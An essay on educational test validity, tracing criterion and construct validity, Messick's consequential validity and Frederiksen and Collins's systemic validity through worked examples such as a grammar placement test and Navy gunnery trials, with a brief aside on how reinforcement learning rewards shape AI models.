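# Judging tests by what they teach: consequential and systemic validity, from school examinations to AI training

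## What it means to call a test valid

Specialists in educational measurement judge tests mainly by their validity. In everyday speech, a valid test measures what it claims to measure, and the technical meaning starts from there. Since the 1980s, several theorists have argued that a test should also be judged by the teaching and learning it brings about. Consequential validity and systemic validity are two versions of this argument. Both build on older terms, and one ordinary test can illustrate most of them.

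Suppose a university wants to know which of its new students write well enough to skip a first-year composition course. Reading a long essay from each would take weeks, so the university sets forty multiple-choice questions on grammar instead. In one question, students complete the sentence "The list of candidates ___ on the desk" with *is*, *are*, *were* or *have been*. Specialists call each question an item. A machine marks the items in seconds, and the university excuses everyone who gets 28 or more right.

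The university cares about writing ability, which nobody can observe directly. Such an attribute is called a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* as a "postulated attribute of people" that testers assume will show in their test performance. The university has to infer the construct from the score, and here the inference is a long one. A student who picks *is* can match a verb to its subject when someone else has written the sentence and marked the gap. The university concludes from forty such choices that she can plan an argument and carry it through five pages.

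*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the field, traces two of the first published multiple-choice questions to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1915. Kelly had written his dissertation on the unreliability of teachers' marks, and he also wanted to reduce the work of scoring. One of his questions asked children to complete "I cannot ___ the girl who has the flag" with "red", "see" or "come". Within a few years the US Army was testing hundreds of thousands of recruits, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

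Kelly's worry about marking was fair, and it applies to essays too. Cooper (1984), in *The Assessment of Writing Ability*, reviewed the research and found that essay scores were typically far less reliable than multiple-choice scores. A score is reliable to the extent that a student would get the same result from another marker, on another day or with another set of questions. Breland (1983), in *The Direct Assessment of Writing Skill*, named inconsistent readers and the small sample of a person's writing in any one essay among the sources of error. But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so the university needs to know more than how reliable its forty items are before it can decide whether to trust them.

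Validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores for some use, so no one can establish it by inspecting the items. The same score might support the claim that a student knows the conventions of standard English, that she will pass the composition course, or that her old school taught writing well. Good evidence for the first claim may be worthless for the third. Shaw and Crisp (2011), in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, quote the 1974 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's shared rulebook: "No test is valid for all purposes or in all situations".

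### From correlation to constructs

For roughly the first half of the twentieth century, most theorists treated validity as a number belonging to the test. They chose an outside measure, called the criterion, took it to be the real value of the attribute, and calculated how closely the test scores tracked it. They usually used the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. J. P. Guilford gave about the most extreme version of this view in 1946, when he wrote that, broadly speaking, a test is "valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Shaw and Crisp).

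The university could follow this recipe by giving the grammar test in September and correlating the scores with composition grades in December, which would be a study of predictive validity. Or it could set the test and an essay in the same week, which would be a study of concurrent validity. A similar example in Cronbach and Meehl is a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. Both are forms of criterion validity, which is enough for some purposes. An employer, for example, need not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, as long as a block test predicts their job performance.

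The criterion itself may be flawed. Suppose the test's correlation with composition grades is 0.5. The test may be poor, or the grades may be a poor criterion, since they also depend on attendance and on how strict the instructor is. To find out, the university would need a better criterion to check the grades, then a still better one to check that, and so on. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration" for this regress. They also pointed out that a measure can become more trusted than the criterion first used to support it. People first had reason to trust the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch, but now they trust the thermometer over touch.

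Content validity offered a different kind of support. The tester defines a universe of tasks and shows that the items are a fair sample of it. The result depends on how the university defines that universe. Forty items can sample the rules in a grammar handbook very well, but none of them belongs to the writing that first-year students have to do. Shaw and Crisp note as a further weakness that content evidence rests on the judgment of experts, some of whom have a stake in the test, and involves no scores or performances. Reading the items will not reveal how students arrive at their answers.

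Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity for cases where no criterion or universe of content is entirely adequate, which include most of what schools care about. They treated the interpretation of a score as a scientific hypothesis. In their invented example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using X only to predict sweating requires no interpretation of the score. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant, such as that X measures academic aspiration. The investigator therefore gathers more evidence and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which counts against the aspiration explanation.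 The whole pattern establishes the interpretation, including the lack of correlation where none should appear.

This way of working produces predictions about the grammar test that could fail. If the scores reflect writing ability, they should rise over a year of good writing instruction. They should also track the marks that different readers give to essays on different topics more closely than they track students' experience of multiple-choice tests. If a prediction fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the test, in the other measure, or in the university's idea of what writing ability is.

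Construct validity gradually absorbed the other two kinds, so that correlations with a criterion and judgments of content became evidence for or against an interpretation. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, made the most ambitious case for a unified theory that includes the social consequences of using scores. The 2014 edition of the *Standards* defines validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends that wording because it treats interpretation and use as one idea rather than two steps. On this view, the university has to justify excusing students from a course together with its interpretation of their scores, not afterwards. Some theorists disagree and would apply the word "validity" only to the interpretation.

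### Two ways a score can mislead

An interpretation can fail because the test measures too little or because it measures something extra. The first fault, called construct underrepresentation, occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The forty grammar items don't test whether students can find something to say, put it in order, and notice on rereading when one paragraph contradicts another, so a student could be very bad at all three and still score 40.

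England has had a public argument about this fault. The Standards and Testing Agency (2013) described a grammar, punctuation and spelling test for children at the end of primary school. It consisted of short-answer questions and a spelling section, and only the higher-level version included an extended task. Reformers complained that knowing about grammar is only part of being able to write. A later review of the national curriculum recommended an amended test with new tasks to assess composition and the application of grammar. Schools Week's *Curriculum review* lists that recommendation as accepted, but the British Dyslexia Association understood that the government had rejected a new test in favour of changes to the existing one.

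The other fault is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that people's scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Guessing is a simple case. Suppose two students each know the answers to 20 of the 40 items, and each item has four options. One guesses blindly on the remaining 20 and can expect to get five right, for a total of 25. The other has learned from a coaching book to rule out two wrong options on each item by their wording alone, so she can expect to get ten right, for a total of 30. The pass mark is 28, so the university will probably excuse her and send her classmate to the composition course, although they know the same amount of grammar.

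Replacing the items with an essay would not remove both faults. Cooper found that essays may sample a wider range of composition skills, but their scores can also reflect speed under time pressure and penmanship. Multiple-choice scores also tended to overpredict how well minority candidates would do on essay tests. The items may miss something that the essays capture, or the essays may penalise something irrelevant, and the gap alone does not show which. Cooper thought the best measures combined an essay with a multiple-choice section, though the cost could be prohibitive. Ackerman and Smith (1988), in *A comparison of the information provided by essay, multiple-choice, and free-response writing*, also advised using both methods to cover the whole writing process.

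Cooper also reported a close relationship between performance on the two kinds of test, which counts in favour of the cheap one. But a high correlation is compatible with a great deal of underrepresentation. People who read and write a lot may learn grammar and composition together, so a test of one can predict performance in the other fairly well without including any of it. The prediction holds only while people keep learning the two together, and a test that matters to students gives them a reason to study only the one it covers.

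### Measuring and influencing

So far the university has used its test only to find something out. Tests also change what people do, often before anyone has a score. Haertel (2013), in *How is Testing Supposed to Improve Schooling?*, separated the direct effects of testing from indirect ones, such as guiding students' effort, focusing a school system on certain goals, or shaping what the public believes about schools. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, draw the distinction for American schools, where direct uses are actions based on scores, such as selecting or promoting a student. They also call the indirect uses "influencing". For example, a test required for graduation is supposed to make students and teachers work harder at the right things, whatever any particular score means.

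The labels "direct" and "indirect" are a little unfortunate. Wiliam (2013), in *How Is Testing Supposed to Improve Schooling?*, a reply to Haertel's paper of the same title, remarked that a lay person might well reverse them. If a teacher announces a spelling test for Friday, the class will probably learn some spelling because of the announcement, even if the teacher cancels the test on Friday morning. "Measuring uses" and "influencing uses" are plainer terms.

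Wiliam's spelling test contains every word the teacher wants the class to learn that week, so a child who studies only what is on the test still learns everything the teacher wanted. Wiliam calls this a "literal test", a term he takes from the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson. Most tests, including the forty-item grammar test, are representative, meaning that their items stand for a much larger body of skill. People want the scores because of what they imply about things that were not on the test. A student who practises only grammar items may raise her score without improving her essays.

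The two uses also need different evidence. To defend its measuring use, the university would need the kinds of study that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. But suppose local high schools hear about the test and some of their teachers replace the weekly essay with error-spotting drills. Correlating this year's students' test scores with their essay marks wouldn't show whether that happened or how it affected their writing. For influencing uses, Ho and Polikoff call for analyses that estimate the effect of a testing policy against an alternative with less testing or accountability. The university might compare the writing of students from schools that prepare for the test with that of students from otherwise similar schools that don't.

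Policymakers usually want the same test to certify what students can do and to push schools into teaching it. In the 1970s, for example, many American states began to require a minimum test score for high school graduation, and by the end of the decade at least 29 had statewide minimum competency requirements (Ho and Polikoff). Ho (2022), in *Improving assessment systems by clarifying testing purposes*, argues that no single test can serve all purposes well, and calls it a fallacy that a test can be a high-stakes target and still measure accurately. If he is right, using a test to influence schools makes it a worse measure, though the influence may still be worth having.

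Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI models, uses scores to change the model directly. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, often several times, and a scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward. If the task has a definite check, the scorer can be a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer against a reference or rule, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running code to see whether it works. An essay or a piece of advice may have no such check, so developers often use a reward model instead, which is a second model trained on judgments about which of two responses is better and used to score whole responses. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the first model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. If two attempts out of eight reach the right solution, the model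 becomes slightly more likely to do what it did in those two. Over many thousands of rounds, these small changes add up in the same way whether an answer scored well through the skill the developers wanted or through a lucky guess.

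## Messick's case for counting consequences

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, argued for about two decades that if a test changes what people study, or how schools treat them, those changes are also evidence about the test. He started from two questions that look separate.

Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, asked whether a test adequately measures what people take it to measure, and whether they should use it for a proposed purpose. He considered the first question scientific, to be answered with the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl had described. The second was ethical, and answering it required appraising the likely social consequences of using the test. The university with the grammar test therefore has to find out whether its forty items measure writing ability. It also has to decide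 whether to excuse students from a course based on their scores, given what might happen to the students it excuses, the students it doesn't, and the schools that prepare them.

Messick thought the scientific and ethical questions overlapped too much for a test developer to answer the first and leave the second to somebody else. Nobody can judge a use without knowing what the scores mean, since their meaning is the reason to expect them to be relevant to that use or to predict anything. An interpretation also reflects values, even before anyone acts on it. He concluded that validity rests on ethical as well as evidential grounds.

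### The four cells

Crossing evidence and consequences with interpretation and use gives four combinations. Messick (1981), in *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests*, worked through them for intelligence, competence, mastery and scholastic ability. The best-known version is a table that Messick (1989), in *Validity*, put into a 91-page chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*:

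| | Interpreting scores | Using scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential basis | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility |
| Consequential basis | Value implications | Social consequences |

For the grammar test, construct validity covers all the evidence for treating a score of 28 as a sign of writing ability. Before using the scores, the university also needs evidence that they are relevant to its purpose and that the benefits of testing justify the costs. A test could measure writing ability fairly well and still be useless here, for instance if the composition course mainly teaches students to work with sources. Value implications are the judgments that come with a construct's name and the theory behind it. Social consequences are the effects of using the scores, including unintended ones.

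Messick warned that the cells overlap. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes the table as a "progressive matrix", with construct validity in every cell and further requirements added from one cell to the next. By 1995 his cell for social consequences also contained construct validity, relevance, utility and value implications. So to appraise the effects of its test, the university would have to know what the scores meant as well as who gained and who lost.

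### What a label implies

The cell for value implications is probably the least familiar. Messick's example was a behaviour that one tester labels "flexibility versus rigidity" and another "confusion versus consistency". Under the first label, someone who keeps changing her approach to a sorting puzzle looks adaptable, and a researcher might check whether she is also good at solving new problems. Under the second, she looks muddled, and the researcher might count her mistakes.

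In a 1993 review, Shepard described how one test's label affected children's schooling. The publishers of the Gesell School Readiness Screening Test said it measured "developmental maturity". The phrase suggests a biological process, so parents and teachers found it reasonable to accept the publishers' advice that low-scoring children should wait until they matured. But the tasks closely resembled those in preschool intelligence tests. In one study, the scores correlated 0.61 with an intelligence test and 0.64 with a test of developmental tasks drawn from the psychologist Jean Piaget's work, so there was little reason to think the test measured maturity rather than intelligence.

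If the publishers had called the test an intelligence test, more people might have asked what opportunities the children had had to learn, and whether teaching would help them more than waiting. Comparative studies found that an extra year before regular kindergarten brought no academic benefit and did some emotional harm. Yet, as Shepard complained, people treated these as studies of school programmes and did not connect them with the test's validity.

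### Six aspects of construct validity

The 1995 article kept the matrix and added a second scheme, in which Messick divided construct validity into six aspects:

- Content: whether the tasks are relevant to the construct, represent all its important parts and are technically sound.
- Substantive: whether people doing the tasks actually use the mental processes that the theory of the construct predicts.
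- Structural: whether the scoring combines responses in a way that fits the structure of the construct.
- Generalizability: whether the scores keep their meaning across groups, settings and tasks.
- External: whether the scores have the strong and weak relations with other measures that the theory predicts.
- Consequential: what values an interpretation carries as a basis for action, and what effects the test has or might have.

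Some of these are easy to overlook. The university adds up its forty items into one total, so a student who is very weak at verb agreement can make up for it with excellent punctuation. That may be a poor way to decide who needs a course, even if every item is good. Messick made the same structural criticism of a proposed scheme for validating an algebra placement test.

Messick let testers leave out some kinds of evidence, provided they argued that the case for the test held without it. A new test has no actual effects to study yet, and a small one may have too few takers for useful correlations. He also did not want a separate type of validity for consequences. He explicitly rejected the phrase "consequential validity", though it has become the common name for his idea.

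### The argument in steps

Put together from the 1979 report, the 1989 chapter and the 1995 article, the case for the consequential aspect goes roughly as follows:

1. People interpret scores in order to act on them.
2. Interpretations carry values, and these influence the action.
3. The effects of the action can reveal defects in what people took the scores to mean.
4. So evidence about effects belongs in validation.

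The first premise is true of most tests that matter. American courts have also treated it as a legal matter. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to job performance. Shepard quotes the Court's ruling that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

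Shepard became stricter about tests used only for research. In 1993 she allowed that a researcher comparing children's language development across cultures might need only the interpretation half of the matrix. By 2016 she was pointing out that a test can be wrong for a research use too. Suppose researchers want to know whether teaching only phonics, the relation between letters and sounds, makes children better readers. If their reading test covers phonics and vocabulary but not comprehension, they can't answer the question with it, even if no school ever sees the scores.

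The second premise gives testers a reason to examine their labels, but Messick needs the third to treat effects as evidence. Cronbach and Meehl had described a construct as part of a "nomological network", a web of predicted relations with other things people can observe. Messick added the intended effects of testing to this network. A school that reads a low readiness score as "this child will do better by waiting a year" is making a prediction. Researchers can test it by comparing children who waited with similar children who didn't. If the children who waited do no better, the interpretation has failed, much as it would if an expected correlation didn't appear.

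Unintended effects are useful in a different way, because they can show an investigator where to look. Suppose the university notices that the students it excused from composition are writing poor essays a year later, and that most of them come from two high schools. It then finds that both schools taught the coaching-book trick of ruling out options by their wording. The university has learned something about what a score of 30 means from an effect it had not predicted.

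Messick also wanted testers to consider effects that have not happened yet. He admitted to "some trepidation" because forecasting is difficult, but thought that with a forecast, people would know what to monitor and have time to prevent harm. He suggested comparing a proposed test with its alternatives. An employer worried about productivity, for instance, could train people instead of selecting them.

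### When a bad effect counts against validity

Messick wrote in 1995 that a bad effect counts against a test's validity if it can be traced to construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. He wanted to know "how the consequences came about and what determined them". He rejected the rule that a test with bad effects is invalid, although popular accounts often reduce his argument to it.

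Two invented cases show the difference. A school district gives its fourteen-year-olds a science test, and those who score 60 per cent or more may take an advanced course. Most pupils average 70, but two groups average only 45, and hardly any of their members get in.

The pupils in the first group arrived in the country recently and read English slowly. The test puts simple questions about electric circuits in long paragraphs. When the district tries an equivalent version in short sentences and reads it aloud, these pupils average 67 and the majority average 71. The gap falls from 25 points to 4, so most of the original gap came from reading. Messick called this fault construct-irrelevant difficulty. The district has been keeping pupils out of a science course largely because they read English slowly, and that counts against its use of the scores.

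The pupils in the other group read well, but their school had no science teacher for most of the year. They average 46 on the plain version because nobody taught them how circuits work. Their exclusion may do as much harm and may be more unjust, but the scores accurately reflected what they knew. Messick classed harms like this as problems of social policy. The remedy is to teach the pupils science, since dropping the circuit questions would narrow the gap without adding to what they know.

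A score of 45 therefore means different things in the two groups, which is also a fairness problem. Messick (1998), in *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use*, argued that a test's fairness depends on whether its construct validity is comparable across groups.

The conclusion about the untaught pupils holds only if the district treats their scores as a record of what they know now. If it treats the scores as a measure of aptitude for science, the lack of a teacher lowers them for a reason unrelated to aptitude, and the harm does count against validity. This problem came before a court in California in *Larry P. v. Riles*. In 1972, the court issued an injunction against using IQ tests to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The school district had claimed that black children with scores below 75 could not benefit from ordinary teaching. Shepard thinks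 the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other setting, but not a valid way to decide whether a child could benefit from a regular classroom.

The verdict on the slow readers can change too. Suppose the advanced course depends on a dense textbook, and the district only wants to predict who will pass. Messick accepted that reading skill is then relevant, because the performance the test predicts also requires it. The district could defend its wordy test as a predictor, but not as a measure of what pupils know about science. (Someone might still ask why the course needs that textbook.)

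Tracing an effect to its source thus depends on what the tester includes in the construct, which Messick called a "tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct defined by the American council of mathematics teachers. A tester accused of penalising poor writers could adopt the broader construct and no longer count the penalty as a fault. Messick answered that testers must argue, with evidence, that the disputed skill belongs to the construct. That is reasonable, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement and makes the choice of label more important than it first appears.

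The same restriction applies to effects on teaching. If high schools near the university replace essays with error-spotting drills, the university can trace the change to construct underrepresentation, because the test omits composition and students can stop writing essays without losing points. But if the schools dropped essays because they lost half their English teachers, the test did not cause the change. Messick thought that every test leaves out part of its construct, so an omission that did little harm when nobody prepared for the test may become serious once schools start teaching to it.

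Good effects need evidence as well. In the 1990s reformers promised that performance assessments, such as essays and portfolios of students' work, would improve teaching. Messick wanted evidence that they did, and in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (1996) he questioned claims that such tests are likely to have the systemic validity that Frederiksen and Collins described.

Messick's position on harms that can't be traced to a fault in the test is less clear. He called them a matter of social policy. But he also defined validity as a summary of the evidence for score interpretation and use and of their actual and potential consequences, and his matrix includes an appraisal of the test's overall worth. The argument from the three premises supports only the narrower position that effects matter for what they reveal about the scores. To count every harm in judging validity, Messick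 would need something more, perhaps a moral premise that people who promote a test are responsible for what follows from it.

A national panel on special education that Messick helped to lead in 1982 came close to the wider view. It held that an assessment used to place children should lead to teaching that helps them. On Shepard's account, even a good measure of reading comprehension would not be valid for placement if the placements didn't work. The placements could fail entirely because the class was badly taught. That failure counts against the scores only because the school's interpretation of them includes a claim that the class will help.

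### Shepard's objection to the matrix

Shepard agreed with Messick that a test's effects belong in validation, but she thought his table made people less likely to study them. Her 1993 review raised three objections. The separate rows suggest that investigators can finish the science before they turn to values. Construct validity names both one cell and the whole, so readers can't tell how much it covers. And the table doesn't show which questions someone must answer before using a test. Since construct validation never ends, researchers who start in the first cell can stay there indefinitely. She observed that typical investigations never reach consequences.

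She proposed starting from another question: "What does the testing practice claim to do?" She illustrated it with an example from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which a college uses an algebra test to send students either to calculus or to a remedial course. The college assumes that the test measures the algebra that calculus requires, that the remedial course teaches that algebra effectively, and that students who already know it would gain little from the course. Studies of the test's content can't support the assumption that the remedial course is effective. Likewise, the university with the grammar test would have to show that its composition course improves the writing of the students it sends there.

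By 2016 Shepard had become more critical of the matrix, writing that it "was a mistake because it led to false dichotomies". She saw two such dichotomies in the work of theorists who wanted a narrower concept of validity. Gregory Cizek separated the meaning of scores from the justification of their use, as the matrix's columns do, and Paul Newton and Stuart Shaw separated scientific from ethical evaluation, as its rows do.

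Shepard objected to the first split, arguing that evidence about meaning already depends on use. Suppose a state has just adopted new curriculum standards, and researchers want to check whether a test matches the curriculum. They should compare the test with the new standards if the state is using it to judge districts' progress towards them, but with the old standards if the state is using it to decide whether students taught under those may graduate. She also objected to the second split, arguing that values enter the technical work itself, for example when test developers choose who reviews the items or which differences between groups to remove. She thought the table had misled people into crediting Messick with adding consequences to validity. The first edition of *Educational Measurement*, published in 1951, had already treated validity as a question of how well a test serves its purpose.

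The philosopher Orton (1998), in *Samuel Messick's Consequential Validity*, opposed merging the rows. He defended the distinction between evidence and values because people can be confused about either one separately. Physicists understand electrons well, but that doesn't settle whether a state should electrocute a murderer. Conversely, few people object morally to praising schoolchildren, but the effect of praise on achievement is poorly understood. Orton also feared that people who blur the two kinds of question may end up treating children as things to be managed.

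His point seems right, but it doesn't justify the order of work that Shepard objected to. Before a school uses a readiness test, it needs to answer both the factual question of whether an extra year helps a child and the moral question of whether it may risk distressing some children to help others. Shepard accepted that research cannot settle pure choices of value, such as whether every high school student should follow an academic curriculum. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether, in practice, separate rows encourage people to ignore the lower one. Shepard had good evidence of the neglect, but she also suggested other causes for the gap between theory and practice, including old habits, the difficulty of construct validation and a lack of complete examples to copy. A better table would therefore probably have closed only part of the gap.

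## Systemic validity and tests that build the skill they measure

Messick treated a test's effects mainly as evidence about its scores. Norman Frederiksen, a psychologist at the same organisation, was more interested in how tests affected schools. *The Real Test Bias* (Frederiksen, 1981) used "test bias" to mean a bias in teaching, away from whatever the tests leave out, although the phrase usually meant that a test was unfair to some group of candidates.

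His argument was partly about money. Multiple-choice tests were so much cheaper than tests in which students construct their own answers that they had "virtually driven out" the other kind. When governments hold schools accountable for results, schools come under pressure to raise their scores on whichever tests the governments use, and these were usually multiple-choice. Schools then have little reason to teach anything that multiple-choice questions don't test.

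Frederiksen concluded that a test's format made little difference to what it measured for basic skills, but mattered for complex problem solving. One of his tests described a situation and asked people to write down as many possible causes as they could. He and his colleagues found that it measured considerably different skills from a multiple-choice version, probably because someone who picks a cause from a list doesn't have to think of one. He suspected that the usual formats encouraged schools to teach "crystallized" intelligence, the use of knowledge and procedures already learned, and discouraged teaching that might develop "fluid" intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems.

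Researchers in language testing use the term washback for a test's influence, good or bad, on what teachers and learners do. For example, a teacher might replace essays with error-spotting drills because of a test, or a student might start holding conversations in French because her French examination now includes one.

### The Navy gunnery schools

Frederiksen's own example of good washback came from his work on the selection and training of naval personnel during the Second World War. As he recalled in an article also called *The Real Test Bias* (Frederiksen, 1984), trainee gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain a ship's guns, learned from lectures and manuals and then took written tests. Tests of reading and verbal ability predicted their grades better than mechanical tests did, even though the job consists largely of taking guns apart. His team introduced tests in which the trainees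 worked on real guns. The trainees did badly, and their instructors complained that the tests were too hard. But soon, without being told to change the course, the instructors had cleared out the classroom chairs to make room for more guns, and the trainees were practising on them. Scores rose, and mechanical tests became the best predictors of grades.

Frederiksen had described the tests in 1946, in a chapter for the National Defense Research Committee, which organised much of America's wartime military research. For the 20 mm gun, each trainee moved between three stations and did 22 small jobs, such as removing the barrel or reassembling the trigger mechanism, while a proctor circled "yes" or "no" for each. The new tests apparently changed the teaching without entirely replacing written tests. After each week on a particular gun, trainees took a written test, a test of identifying parts,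 and a performance test.

The story is good evidence that a test can change teaching, because it describes a visible change, the removal of the chairs. It is weaker evidence of how much better the trainees became, because Frederiksen told it some forty years later and had no comparison with a school that kept its old tests. The change in predictors is also less impressive than it looks. Once grades included work on guns, mechanical ability would have predicted them better even if the teaching had stayed the same. But a trainee could hardly get better at reassembling a trigger mechanism in front of a proctor without learning part of his future job.

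### A test inside a system

John Frederiksen and Allan Collins developed a general theory of effects like these in *A systems approach to educational testing* (1989). The paper concerns tests used as critical measures of results in an educational system that adapts to them. They called a test systemically valid if it causes changes in curriculum, teaching and students' learning strategies that develop the cognitive traits the test is meant to measure. The evidence for systemic validity would be an improvement in those traits after the test has been in place for some time.

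That evidence has to be about the skill itself, because the coaching-book trick alone can raise grammar scores. The university would need a second measure that nobody has prepared for, such as an unannounced essay.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When scores matter, teachers and students adapt to the test.
2. They put more effort into whatever raises scores and less into whatever doesn't.
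3. Depending on the test, the effort that raises scores may develop the skill or bypass it.
4. Test designers can make it more likely that this effort develops the skill.
5. So designers should plan for the adaptation, and people should judge a test partly by the skill that results from it.

The first two premises are plausible wherever a test has serious consequences, but they don't hold everywhere. If local high schools never hear about the university's test, it won't affect their teaching and can't be systemically valid, however good its questions are. The same test could therefore be systemically valid in one country and not in another.

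The third premise is about where the easiest points are. On the grammar test, a student can gain five points with the coaching-book trick. The gun test offered few such points. Most tests fall between these two, and what students do depends on how much time and effort each kind of preparation takes and how many points it earns.

If a test meets the standard, teachers can prepare students for it and educate them at the same time. *Validating Assessment for Learning*, which compares this approach with Messick's, credits Frederiksen and Collins with making teaching to the test "a valid activity".

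### Designing an essay examination

Frederiksen and Collins proposed principles for designing such tests. Suppose the university follows them and replaces its forty grammar items with an essay examination, and that local high schools care how their students do. Each candidate reads three short articles that disagree about whether a town should close its centre to cars. She has ninety minutes to write an argument for one policy, and she returns the next morning to revise it.

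This examination is fairly direct, in that candidates do what the university cares about instead of something that merely correlates with it. E. F. Lindquist had already recommended this in 1951, writing that test questions should require people "to do the same things, however complex" that they must do in the situations of interest (quoted in Linn, Baker and Dunbar, 1991, *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*). Lindquist's reason was good measurement. Frederiksen and Collins added that if schools are going to practise for the test anyway, its tasks should be worth practising.

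The examination must also have enough scope to cover the knowledge and skills that good writing requires. If every year's task is an argument about town planning, schools can neglect explanation and summary. The university could publish a list of six kinds of writing and set two of them each year without announcing which two. The Navy schools faced a similar problem because a full overhaul of a torpedo engine took too long to test. They could give different classes different ten-minute samples of the job, so that each class had to prepare for all of it.

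Linn and colleagues retell a case that shows what happens when a test's scope is too narrow. A geometry teacher in New York had won recognition for his students' performance on the state's Regents examination, which he achieved by having them memorise the twelve proofs that might appear. Writing out a proof is a direct test of geometry, more so than a multiple-choice question, but his students could do it from memory because there were only twelve to learn.

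Essay marks also need to be reliable, and Frederiksen and Collins wanted to achieve this by training the scorers. The naval work suggests that a good scoring method can help a great deal. When four instructors judged metal objects that trainees had made, the correlations between instructors' ratings ranged from −0.11 to 0.55. With tapered gauges that measured how far each piece departed from its specifications, the correlations rose to 0.93 and 0.94. An argument can't be measured with a gauge, but the university can at least tell its scorers to mark the handling of evidence, the organisation and the sentences separately, and have them practise on the same essays until they mostly agree.

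Even if readers agreed perfectly, scores would still contain error, because a student may write well about traffic and badly about poetry. Linn and colleagues report that in studies of writing tests, the choice of task tended to cause more variation in scores than the choice of reader. If the university can do a little more marking, adding a third essay will probably reduce error more than adding a third reader.

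The remaining principles are meant to help students use the examination to improve. It should be transparent, so that students understand the standards well enough to judge their own work. The university would publish exemplars, which are real essays at each level with the readers' marks and reasons. It would train teachers and students to score essays, including their own, and let students take the examination more than once.

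Suppose a student gets 5 out of 6 for organisation in the autumn but only 2 for her use of evidence. She has already learned to score other people's essays, so she reads two exemplars that got 5 for evidence. Both writers explain why a reasonable person might trust the opposing article before they say what is wrong with it. She had only called it "biased". She scores her own essay again, agrees with the 2, rewrites that part, and takes the examination again in the spring. The topic is different the second time so that she can't just memorise her improved essay.

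All this is expensive. If 2,000 candidates write two essays each, and two readers each spend six minutes on every essay, the marking takes 800 hours, and a second attempt could double that. Norman Frederiksen had suggested that schools might justify the greater cost of such tests by using them in teaching, for practice and feedback. That seems fair for the student who rewrote her argument, since she learned about writing by doing the examination. It is less convincing if students receive only a score, three months later.

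### Eight criteria for a promising test

Linn and colleagues sympathised with this kind of reform, but they complained that its supporters too often assumed a realistic task to be a valid one. They proposed eight criteria for judging any assessment, which would lead to questions like these about the essay examination:

| Criterion | What the university would ask |
|---|---|
| Consequences | Do schools now teach more writing, or only a formula for this examination? |
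| Fairness | Do some candidates lose marks for reasons unrelated to writing, or lack the teaching they need? |
| Transfer and generalizability | Does a good mark predict good writing on other topics and in other forms? |
| Cognitive complexity | Do candidates work out an argument or reproduce one from memory? |
| Content quality | Do experts think the articles and questions are worth the students' time? |
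| Content coverage | Which kinds of writing does the examination omit? |
| Meaningfulness | Do students find the task worthwhile? |
| Cost and efficiency | Do the benefits justify the marking? |

Several of these can conflict. Essays take so long that the university can set only a few, and those may cover less ground than forty quick items would. Linn and colleagues accepted that traditional tests might have the advantage in coverage.

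They also had evidence that realistic tasks don't remove differences between groups. In the 1988 round of a national survey of American students, white students scored higher on average than black students in reading, tested mostly with multiple-choice questions, by 0.70, 0.65 and 0.67 standard deviations at grades 4, 8 and 12. In writing, tested with essays, the gaps were 0.72, 0.68 and 0.62. These figures give little support to the hope that essays alone would close the gap, though they don't show whether either test was unfair.

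Linn and colleagues were most sceptical about directness and transparency. Frederiksen and Collins valued both for their expected effects on teaching, so someone has to check that the effects occur. Linn and colleagues suggested that a twenty-minute essay test might lead schools to spend a lot of time on short compositions written to a formula that earns high marks. They also discussed a mathematics question from California about a boy who knows that half the students at his school get into the local public university and half into a private college. He concludes that he is bound to get into one of them, and students have to explain why he may be wrong. The question seems impossible to answer without thinking, but if a very similar one appeared every year in a test that mattered to schools, students could memorise a highly rated explanation.

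Published exemplars carry the same risk, because an essay that shows students how to treat an opponent fairly also gives them a paragraph they can copy. New topics and readers who can recognise a stock paragraph reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Keeping the standards secret would be worse for honest students, who would have to guess what the readers wanted.

### Good effects on teaching and bad effects on students

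A test can be systemically valid and still do harm that counts against it on Messick's view. Suppose the essay examination works as planned. Schools assign an essay every week, and their students' writing improves, even on tasks they haven't prepared for. But candidates write by hand, and tired readers give lower marks to untidy scripts. As a result, the university sends some good writers with bad handwriting to a composition course they don't need. The good washback makes the examination systemically valid, but Messick would count the misplacements against the use of its scores, because they result from construct-irrelevant variance.

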